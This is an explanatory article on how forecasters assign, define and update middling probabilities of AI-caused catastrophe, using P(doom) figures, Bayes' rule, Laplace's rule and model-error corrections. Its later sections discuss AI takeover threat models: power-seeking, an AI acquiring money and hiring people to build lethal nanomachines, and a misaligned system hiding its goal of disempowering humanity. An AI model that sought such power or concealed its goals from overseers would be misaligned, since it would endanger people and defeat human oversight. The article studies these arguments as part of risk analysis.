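# Middling probabilities of catastrophe: how forecasters justify, state and revise them

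## What it means to give an unprecedented catastrophe a probability

Forecasters sometimes give a probability to a disaster that has never happened, such as a 10% chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. Those who give such a figure have no record of past cases to support it, but they reject both the view that the danger is negligible and the view that disaster is all but certain. An estimate like this, from roughly 1% to 90%, is a middling probability. Most current examples concern AI and are informally called P(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and asteroid impact raise the same questions, but forecasters there have more of a record, or better measurements, to check their answers against.

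In a widely reported example from September 2026, Evan Hubinger replied publicly to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that it and its rival OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, wrote that he and others there sincerely think AI might kill every human being. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduced his post in full. Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low but was concerned about later systems that might improve themselves. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

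The ">" makes this a lower bound, so 11% and 60% would both fit. A reader also needs to know what kind of probability Hubinger meant, what event it refers to, by when and on what assumptions, and what would change his mind.

### Frequency, chance and credence

People use the word "probability" for at least three things. A frequency is the share of repeated cases in which something happens, such as the share of houses in a city that burn down in a year. A physical chance is a property of a physical system and doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. For example, an atom with a half-life of ten years has a 50% chance of decaying within ten years. A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1.

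Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* set Hubinger's figure beside the slightly higher 2026 playoff odds of the Jets, an American football team. The playoff odds draw on decades of games, but there is no comparable record of civilizations that built superintelligent AI. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to Hubinger's number because nobody has observed an extinction that AI caused, and no field has a record of predicting one.

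Forecasters cannot calculate a physical chance either, because the outcome depends on machines that engineers have not yet built and decisions that companies and governments have not yet made, and nobody has a theory that derives a chance from these. A physical chance may still exist, but people can only hold opinions about its size, and those opinions combine into a credence. Someone who finds chances of 5% and 15% equally plausible, and rules out all others, has a credence of (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 15%) = 10%. A credence can also be middling when the outcome is already settled. An asteroid's path over the next few years is nearly fixed, and the impact probability that astronomers publish reflects the error in their measurements of its orbit.

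So Hubinger's number can only be a credence, but that is a smaller weakness than it may seem. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random variation among similar cases, which study cannot remove, from lack of knowledge, which study can reduce. Frequencies describe the variation well. For lack of knowledge, the paper reports, risk scientists often suggest subjective probabilities, which express an assessor's uncertainty given the evidence.

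A credence is meaningful only if 10% and 20% mean different things. Wilson and colleagues recommend comparing the outcome with familiar events. An assessor who puts its probability between 25% and 50% considers it at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as heads in one. An assessor who gives it 10% considers it less likely than three heads in a row (12.5%) but more likely than four (about 6%).

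A probability can be defined by the bets a person should accept. Someone with a 10% credence in an event should pay up to $10 for a ticket worth $100 if it happens, and should sell such a ticket for anything above $10. An ordinary bet on extinction fails because nobody would be left to collect. Instead, the person who doubts the danger can pay the worried person now and be repaid $100 in ten years if humanity survives. Someone who puts extinction at 10% expects to repay $90 on average, while someone who puts it at 1% expects to receive $99, so ignoring interest, any upfront payment between those amounts suits both. But at an interest rate of 4% a year, a certain $100 ten years from now is worth only about $68 today, and that $32 discount is larger than the $9 gap between their expectations. Betting is therefore better for defining what a 10% probability means than for finding out who believes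 it.

Scoring rules serve a similar purpose for forecasts. The Brier score, a common one, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 10% gets a penalty of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. If 10% is her real credence, she expects a penalty of (0.1 × 0.81) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.09. Saying 0% would raise the expected penalty to 0.10, and saying 30% would raise it to 0.13, so she minimizes it by stating her real credence. But one outcome cannot show that 10% was the right number, and no one would be left to score the forecast after an extinction. Scores can test only the forecaster's record on other questions.

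### Deep uncertainty

A long-standing objection is that no number is warranted in cases like this. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. In his terms, an insurer with good fire statistics faces risk, while a government wondering whether a new kind of machine will escape its control faces uncertainty.

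Researchers who study long-range planning later widened the idea. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organization RAND, applies the term "deep uncertainty" where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system interact, which probability distributions to use, or how to weigh and value the possible outcomes. This definition includes disagreement as well as ignorance, and disagreement about AI is enormous. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists a P(doom) of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, a founder of the company AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Two people who differ by that much have different models of how AI development works, and more data of the usual kind may not lead them to agree. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of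 neural networks, gave 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who produces such figures is "really just making a wild guess". These statements are consistent, because he was reporting a credence and acknowledging how little evidence supports it.

Not knowing how likely the outcomes are is a different problem from not knowing what the outcomes could be. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) illustrate the first problem, which is easier, with drug safety. Regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it. With the most advanced AI, they argue, analysts cannot even list everything that might go wrong. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has yet imagined.

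Institutions already put numbers on unprecedented catastrophes that people have imagined. Carpenter and colleagues cite a US government program that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The scenario has no precedent, but it specifies a street corner and a wind direction. Insurers can't be given a scenario for a catastrophe no one has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues conclude that when the set of outcomes is indeterminate, "probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning."

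This undermines a number like Hubinger's less than it first appears to, because "AI kills all humans" describes an end state without specifying how the world gets there. It either happens or it doesn't, and a person can have a credence in it without listing the routes. The problem arises when a forecaster builds the number by adding up routes. If the ones she can think of total 6%, she has to decide how much to add for the ones she can't, and her list doesn't determine that amount.

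Deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the full list of outcomes. A forecaster in that position can still have a credence, though people disagree about whether a single number is the best way to express it.

### Event, deadline and condition

A probability of "doom" is unclear until the forecaster defines the word. Scribner notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the three outcomes that people most often confuse. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic means of regaining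 it. Irreversible collapse means that the capacity to preserve or restore a viable human future is permanently lost, even if some people survive. Forecasters also use a cruder threshold, the death of 10% of humanity, because it is easier to verify.

| Event | Who survives | Could humanity recover? | Could it happen without mass death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Nobody | No | Hardly |
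| Permanent disempowerment | Possibly everyone | No, by definition | Yes |
| Death of 10% of humanity | Up to 90% of people | Possibly | No |

Over the same period and from the same cause, the death of 10% of humanity must be at least about as probable as extinction, since killing everyone involves killing a tenth. With the 10% threshold and disempowerment, neither has to be at least as probable as the other. An engineered pandemic could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in charge, and humanity could lose control of its future while its population grew. One person might therefore consistently give 3% for extinction, 12% for the death of a tenth of humanity and 20% for existential catastrophe of any kind, and a careless interviewer could report any of the three as her P(doom).

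Sienicki and Sienicki explain why the extinction figure should usually be the lowest. People live in many places and conditions, so an argument for extinction has to show why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not show this. The 10% threshold needs a stated cause and a time window, because ordinary deaths add up to a tenth of today's population in about thirteen years.

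News outlets attached a single probability from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to very different events. At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his P(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". His answer included no deadline and no definition of "badly". Axios defined P(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the 25% as the chance of a "society-ending disaster", and the headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* applied it to job losses and security risks.

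Amodei's two numbers also add up to 100%, so either he was ignoring mixed outcomes or "badly" covers everything short of a very good one. In both cases his probability of extinction is at most 25% and could be far lower. The unclear meaning of "badly" also prevents comparison with his earlier estimate. In Fortune (2023) he had spoken of a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", and nobody can tell from the two remarks whether he had become more worried or was answering a different question.

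Hubinger did name an event and a deadline, but a news summary changed the deadline. The summary under the headline of The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade", although the article's opening sentence keeps his "within the next decade". His wording sets the deadline at September 2036, while the summary's suggests the end of 2029. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would come to about 3.4% by the end of 2029 and about 65% over a century. Hubinger rates today's models as low-risk, which implies that the risk is not constant and that even less of his 10% would fall before 2030. A P(doom) given without a deadline could refer to the risk over any of these periods.

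People quoting a forecast can just as easily add a condition that the forecaster did not state. Maxwell's opening sentence gives Hubinger's figure as the danger "without proper safeguards", a phrase that does not appear in Hubinger's post. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that safeguards will prove inadequate, and puts extinction at 22% if they do and 2% if they do not. Her overall credence is (0.4 × 22%) + (0.6 × 2%) = 10%. Reading that 10% as the risk without adequate safeguards would understate her estimate for that case by more than half. A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that something else happens first, and it is useful as long as the condition is stated with it. Scribner's chart of expert estimates is an example, with figures that cover 2025 to 2030 and assume that AI development continues on its current business path. Even so, readers would need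 a threshold for "catastrophic harm" before they could compare these estimates with Hubinger's.

### Odds and Bayes' rule

Little constrains credences in unprecedented events, so it matters how forecasters revise them in response to news. Revisions are easiest to calculate in odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A credence of 10% is odds of 0.10 to 0.90, or 1 to 9. Amodei's 25% is 1 to 3, and Yampolskiy's 99.99% is 9,999 to 1.

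Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Write *C* for the catastrophe and *E* for the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating credences, then reads:

P(*C* given *E*) / P(not-*C* given *E*) = [P(*C*) / P(not-*C*)] × [P(*E* given *C*) / P(*E* given not-*C*)]

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under the other. The overall probability of the evidence cancels out, so a forecaster doesn't have to estimate it.

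Odds of 1 to 9 are a probability of 10%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 changes the odds to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18%. Counting cases gives the same answer. At 10%, the catastrophe happens in 100 of 1,000 possible futures and not in the other 900. If the evidence turns up in 40% of the catastrophic futures and 20% of the safe ones, it appears in 40 of the former and 180 of the latter, and 40 out of 220 is about 18%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction, with a likelihood ratio of one half, would change the original odds to 1 to 18 and lower the probability to about 5%.

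The rule is exact, but its inputs are uncertain. There is no record of how often a given laboratory finding precedes an AI catastrophe, so forecasters must judge the likelihood ratio. The rule also doesn't supply the starting odds. Someone who begins at 1 to 999 and sees the same evidence ends at about 0.2%, and has reasoned as correctly as the person who ended at 18%.

A forecaster who gives an unprecedented catastrophe a 10% chance has to justify starting near 10% rather than 0.1% or 90%, without a record of past cases to support the choice. When she states the number, she has to make clear what it refers to and how firmly she holds it. She also has to revise it by the right amount as evidence comes in.

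## Why ignorance and fallible arguments count against both extremes

### Why ignorance does not mean 50%

The simplest way to choose a starting probability without a record of past cases is to use the principle of indifference. Under this principle, a person who knows nothing about which of K outcomes is more likely gives each a probability of 1/K. AI either causes an existential catastrophe or it doesn't, so K is 2 and the catastrophe gets 50%.

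But K, the number of outcomes, depends on how someone writes the list. There might be no catastrophe because nobody builds a powerful enough AI, because people build one and keep control of it, or because it escapes their control and does no lasting harm. Listing these separately makes four outcomes, and the probability of catastrophe drops to 1/4. If someone instead splits the catastrophe into extinction and permanent disempowerment and keeps "no catastrophe" as one outcome, the probability rises to 2/3, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. The principle works for a die because its six faces are physically alike, which is a reason to prefer the list of six, but possible futures have no such symmetry.

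Many people answer "50%" because they have no idea, not because they are applying the principle. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) examined surveys in which people's estimates of the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking, clustered oddly at exactly 50. In two studies they traced the cluster to open-ended scales, on which some people wrote 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", or no idea. It vanished when respondents chose from a scale with explicit options. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that their 1,202 participants were less prone to the fifty-fifty response when they received probabilities as numbers rather than only as words. A P(doom) of 50% from a quick interview may therefore mean "I don't know", and averaging it with considered estimates would be a mistake.

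The way an analyst lists outcomes also shifts more careful answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probabilities lean toward an equal share for each event the analyst lists. They suspect that a typical respondent starts from equal shares and adjusts too little. Sometimes a change of wording is enough. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* discusses the question of whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. A respondent who thinks of "hotter" and "not hotter" is drawn toward 1/2, while one who compares Sunday with each of the other six days is drawn toward 1/7. Two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the bias. So a questionnaire that lists five ways for civilization to end, plus "none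 of these", will tend to produce a higher total risk estimate than one that asks a yes-or-no question.

A smaller number can rest on the same mistake. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. He assumed that an event he knew little about must have at least a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Most events that can be described are less likely than that, and people are rightly confident that many of them won't happen, even when they can't give an exact probability.

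### What a record without disasters implies

A record in which the disaster has never happened is still evidence, and an old formula turns it into a number. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an event with an unknown but constant chance *p* of happening in each trial. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, and the event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is

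(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If each trial has probability *p* of producing an event, the chance of *n* quiet trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long quiet record makes high values of *p* implausible but doesn't rule out low ones. Averaging *p* over all its possible values, weighted by how well each fits the record, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) for an event in the next trial.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. With 81 quiet years, Laplace's rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2%, for the next year. The ten-year risk is slightly less than ten times that, because each further quiet year would lower the estimate for the year after. The probability of ten more quiet years is

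82/83 × 83/84 × … × 91/92 = 82/92 ≈ 89%

which leaves about 11% for at least one use of a nuclear weapon in the next ten years. That is a middling probability from a record with no cases in it. The event here is any wartime use, though, and a single detonation would fall far short of killing 10% of humanity.

The result depends on the prior, the forecaster's credences before she sees the record. It also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that she treats as comparable. The same method gives very different ten-year risks when either one changes:

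| Event | Record and prior | Risk over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon used in war | 81 quiet years, all values of *p* equally plausible at first | 11% |
| Nuclear weapon used in war | 81 quiet years, prior with more weight near 0 and 1 (the Jeffreys prior) | 6% |
| Nuclear weapon used in war | 81 quiet years, initial guess of 1 in 1,000 a year, held as firmly as if 1,000 years of data supported it | 0.9% |
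| Nuclear weapon used in war | 82 years including 1945, which counts as a year of use | 20% |
| Human extinction | About 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 0.003% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 70 years since AI research began as a field | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | Four years since the release of ChatGPT | 67% |

The last figure is absurd because Laplace's rule is being applied to a very short record. Four quiet years provide almost no evidence, so the answer comes almost entirely from the assumption that every value of *p* was equally plausible, including values near 1. Eighty-one years constrain the answer more, which is why the first two nuclear estimates differ only by a factor of two. But the rule treats every year alike, ignoring changes in arsenals and alliances and counting a year with a near miss the same as a calm one.

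For AI, the estimated risk depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone* notes that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of about 0.001% per decade, and guesses that the true figure for humans is a hundred times lower still. That is a reasonable estimate of the natural risk to a species, but it is weak evidence about a danger that no mammal has faced before. *Critical review of The Precipice* instead uses past predictions of the end of the world as its reference class, and urges skepticism because their record is so poor. But no one could have recorded a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record on that exact question could only contain failures. The skeptic's case is better for predictions that civilization would collapse, because a collapse would have left witnesses.

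### Which outcome is the default

Suppose disaster requires five things to go wrong, and a forecaster who has no idea about any of them gives each a 50% chance. If they are independent, the risk is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose safety requires five things to go right. On the same assumptions, the chance of safety is about 3% and the risk is about 97%. The same uncertainty lowers the estimate in the first case and raises it in the second, so people can't use uncertainty to argue for a higher or lower estimate until they agree on which outcome requires several things to happen.

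*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that the effect of uncertainty depends on whether success or failure is the default. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work. Aviation is its example of default success, because after decades of engineering a crash usually takes several independent failures at once. New software is its example of default failure, because it usually crashes on its first run and fixing one bug exposes the next. In the essay, Alice sees no solution to the technical or the political problem of AGI and assigns a high probability to doom. Bob replies that she should lower it because people are bad at predicting technology. But if Alice is right that failure is the default, being bad at prediction makes things worse. Similarly, a security engineer who thinks a system is insecure should not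 be reassured to hear that she doesn't fully understand it.

The case for expecting failure by default is that engineers fail most often when they attempt something for the first time or face a capable adversary, as in computer security. People building AI are doing the first and may be doing the second. A safety plan that relies on assumptions about what the first superhuman system can and can't do will probably fail if those assumptions are wrong. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland raises a related concern about a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. In a list of steps to catastrophe, safety is what happens if any step fails. Lifland thinks the question should be how humanity would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely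 unlikely, and that the report's framing may bias readers toward low numbers.

On the other side, takeover by AI also requires several conditions. The system has to make long-range plans, stick to its goals, have goals that conflict with human survival, and be able to defeat everyone who tries to stop it. Commenters under the essay make this case. One asks whether developers might get repeated chances to correct a system that reasons in English, since people can read its steps. The same commenter doubted that AI would act on plans at all, but developers now build agents that do. The other objections remain more plausible. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, writes in *Success without dignity* that for roughly human-level systems the problem of aligning AI could plausibly be "easy, trivial or nonexistent", though it could also be "fiendishly hard". If it is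 easy, developers could easily produce aligned systems that far outnumber the misaligned ones.

Another commenter points out that the two sides disagree about what an accident with AI would produce. Failure is the default only if the result is a superintelligence with more or less random goals, and skeptics reject that model. Alice's security engineer already knows that attackers exist and that most systems have holes, whereas Bob may doubt that there will be an attacker. The author accepts that the essay alone should not convince a skeptic that the risk is high. But the essay does show that Bob needs reasons for optimism about AI itself, such as a plausible route to a treaty or evidence that alignment is easy. By the same standard, Alice needs evidence for her model of AI in addition to her analogy with software.

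### Arguments that might be wrong

However strong someone's argument for a number is, it could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. A reader who wants the overall probability has to add the case in which it isn't. Writing *C* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound,

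P(*C*) = P(*C* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*C* given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall probability of catastrophe is then P(*C*) = (0.000001 × 0.999) + (0.1 × 0.001), or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same correction lowers very high estimates. If someone has an argument for a 99% risk, is 80% confident that it is sound, and thinks the risk would be 20% if it were not, her overall credence should be (0.99 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2), or about 83%.

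A middling estimate barely changes unless the argument behind it is quite likely to be wrong. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, an estimate of 10% stays between 9.99% and 10.09%, whatever the probability of catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic, even for careful science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers in a large biomedical database would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Their best example is an influential analysis, done before an American particle collider started up, that put the risk of the collider producing a particle that could destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each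 would make the chance of at least one mistake 0.3%. It did have a gap, because the physicists used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that nobody would be here to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this, and their corrected analysis still found a tiny risk.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a more extreme case. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, asked about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, Europe's largest particle accelerator, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that as an overall credence. Even if the argument had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being mistaken, and the risk of catastrophe were one in a billion if it was, the overall probability would be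 about 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ignorance and fallible arguments don't justify giving every imaginable disaster a 10% probability. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid someone to drop a pencil, since no one can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible mechanism, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world. A safety case can also rest on separate arguments, so that if one fails, another may still hold. The main safety analysis for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three, all of which would have to fail for there to be a danger. The first is that such black holes should decay. The second is that if they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have made similar ones that could destroy the Earth, yet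 it has survived. The third is that even if both of those arguments failed, the survival of dense stars shows that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

The formula therefore counts against extreme confidence without supplying a middling number. To get from a near-zero estimate to 10%, a forecaster needs something like a 50% chance that the argument for safety is flawed and a 20% risk if it is. Arguments about AI are less tested than arguments about particle physics, so a 50% chance of a flaw is not outlandish. But the 20% depends on what the forecaster expects by default, which is disputed. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* describes a forecaster whose model gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, and who lowers this only to 90% even though the model is almost certainly wrong in some way. This forecaster expects most surprises to be bad and gives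 only about 10% to good ones, such as regulation that buys ten years. Nearly all of the 90% therefore rests on what the forecaster expects when the model fails, and Bob, whose expectations differ, would end far lower after the same correction.

### The case for near-certainty

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thinks Carlsmith's 5% is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he gives an 85% chance that developers can build dangerously capable planning systems by 2070. If they can, he gives a 95% chance that aligning such systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that are still attractive to use, and a 95% chance that the misaligned ones will then disempower humanity. The product is 77%. Most of the remaining chance of survival comes from AI arriving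 later than he expects, and he says the figures seem somewhat too low. He has since put the chance of catastrophe within the lifetimes of people now alive above 90%.

The argument rests mainly on three claims. The first is that destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. To end the danger, people would need an AI that carries out one limited and delicate task, such as preventing anyone else from building a destructive system, and then leaves humans in charge. An AI indifferent to people would have many cruder options, such as Soares's example of a swarm of microscopic machines that spreads unnoticed into everyone's bloodstream. The second is that a lack of intelligence is the main obstacle to building such weapons, because an AI with an internet connection could obtain money and hire people to do the physical work. The third is that ability increases in jumps. Knowing 90% of how to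 build such a machine doesn't give 90% of its effect, so people might get little warning.

Carlsmith disputes the third claim. The first airplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved over decades, and a nearly finished nanotechnology might also do impressive things before it worked fully. That would give people time to notice and respond. If Soares is right about the jumps, engineers would have less opportunity to learn from small failures, which is how they usually make a technology safe when it fails by default.

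Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky give a conditional forecast in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone could accept that forecast and still assign a middling overall probability to catastrophe if they think governments have a fair chance of preventing anyone from building "it". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers reports that the book was better than he had expected and helped him organize his thoughts, but that he is still far too uncertain to try to persuade anyone of a particular position.

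A common objection to near-certainty is that AI researchers have overpredicted before. Fake Nous' *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* opens its reply to Yudkowsky with a list of such predictions, including one from 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the world champion in 1997, so the forecast was right about what machines would be able to do but about 29 years too early. Such a record is a reason to doubt a predicted date, but only a weak reason to doubt that the technology will ever arrive. Model error is a more serious problem for near-certainty. Soares's three claims are all about systems that nobody has built, and to hold 99% overall, a forecaster would need to be about 99% sure of catastrophe even if her main argument were wrong.

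### The case for near-zero

The philosopher David Thorstad reviewed the same report and put the risk by 2070 at about 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. He thinks that a claim like this should start with a very low probability, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to raise it. Only extraordinarily strong evidence could raise a probability that low to a few percent.

He defends the low starting point in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He argues that people can invent countless strong claims about the long-term future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they can't all be true. For example, he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He thinks such a claim should get a substantial probability only if someone argues for it, and he objects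 when people assign it 1% and then multiply by enormous stakes. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom he criticizes, replies in the comments that he used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, and that the time of carols is far less credible than the claims at issue.

The standard argument for catastrophe is that an AI with almost any goal would want power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this skips two steps. First, an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help with its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Second, an agent that does pursue power may pursue only a modest amount. The argument for catastrophe works only if AI systems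 want enough power to disempower humanity permanently and are willing to do so for the sake of their goals.

Some researchers have tried to prove that such systems are likely by counting possible goals. In a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent can shut itself down, which leads to a single final state, or stay on and reach several others. If the agent could rank these states in any order, most rankings would favor staying on because it leads to more states. Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same count, most rankings now favor Dreamland. If the count predicts behavior, engineers can easily fix the problem by adding a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much like being shut down, we learn little about what it will do by counting states. The argument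 shares a weakness with the principle of indifference, since its answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

Thorstad also argues that training doesn't choose goals at random. His own values favor helping an old lady across the street over robbing her, and it isn't luck that he avoids the many other crimes he could commit. Language models already show a good understanding of human morals. When he asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right reasons. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's answer to an ethics question doesn't settle what it would do with real power and different incentives. Thorstad also notes that a system with the goal of disempowering humanity would have reason to hide it.

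These objections weaken the argument for catastrophe, but they do not by themselves bring the risk close to 1 in 5 million. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that Thorstad's reasoning is flawed, the risk in that case would have to be below 1 in 5,000 for the total to stay under 1 in 5 million. To get a risk that low, he needs his low starting point, which is the more doubtful part of his case. "Humanity permanently loses control to AI" is much less specific than "everyone must listen to carols", and many different routes could lead to it, so the total risk may not be negligible even if each route is unlikely.

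Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, argues in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) that a 5% risk by 2070 means 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster, which he calls "an awful lot of confidence". The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that 95% is too confident. Titotal's friend was 95% confident that Yellowstone wouldn't erupt, and he should have been far more confident.

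### Middling numbers as a social compromise

A forecaster might choose 10% because 0.01% would look complacent and 95% would look unhinged. The essay about Alice and Bob gives this suspicion some support. Its author had seen Bob plead for humility in one conversation where Bob said 0.5% and Alice about 10%, and in another where Bob said 10% and Alice 90%. Bob's plea thus treated 10% as overconfident in the first conversation and suitably modest in the second. What counts as moderate depends on the views of the people talking. Gowers notes that in some circles a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years is not an extreme position.

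Titotal describes how such a norm could form. A prominent thinker gives 5% for some new danger in a report. Others have that number in mind when asked for their own estimates, and people with less expertise defer to them, until 5% becomes the moderate view. Had the first person said 0.1%, that might have become the norm. The percentage scale may also raise estimates, because people rarely use percentages for anything below 1%. Titotal cites a study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median college graduate put human extinction by 2100 at 5%. When the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for a "1-in-X" answer, the median fell to 1 in 15 million. At least one of these answers must be badly wrong, but the study doesn't show that only the higher one is, since the examples could have pulled answers down just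 as percentages pulled them up.

Social pressure doesn't have to push estimates toward the middle, either. Bensinger suspects that people who work on AI risk state lower numbers in public than their views would support. If everyone were copying a norm, their numbers should also be close together. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed estimates among people worried about AI risk that ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to above 90% for Yudkowsky. That spread is hard to explain as one shared compromise, though smaller groups could still be copying each other.

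It is better to defend a middling probability with reasons that would hold up even if nobody else had stated a number. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky argues that AI could well try to defeat humanity and succeed, but he rejects the inference that people are doomed because they haven't yet worked out how to align it. He takes seriously both that alignment could be easy and that it could be extremely hard. If a forecaster gives 50% to each, and puts the risk at 2% if alignment is easy and 40% if it is hard, her overall estimate is 21%. Someone who disagrees can then dispute the 50%, the 2% or the 40%. A person who chose 21% because it sounded reasonable has no such estimates to defend, and would probably have given a similar number for an unrelated risk, such as an eruption at Yellowstone.

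## Building an estimate from steps and from rival pictures of the world

Forecasters calculate a middling probability in two main ways. They can break the catastrophe into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Or they can describe several ways the world might be, estimate the risk in each, and average, as in the example that gave 21% from equal credences in easy and hard alignment. Both procedures follow from the rules of probability. People disagree about the inputs and, when they average, about which kind of average to take.

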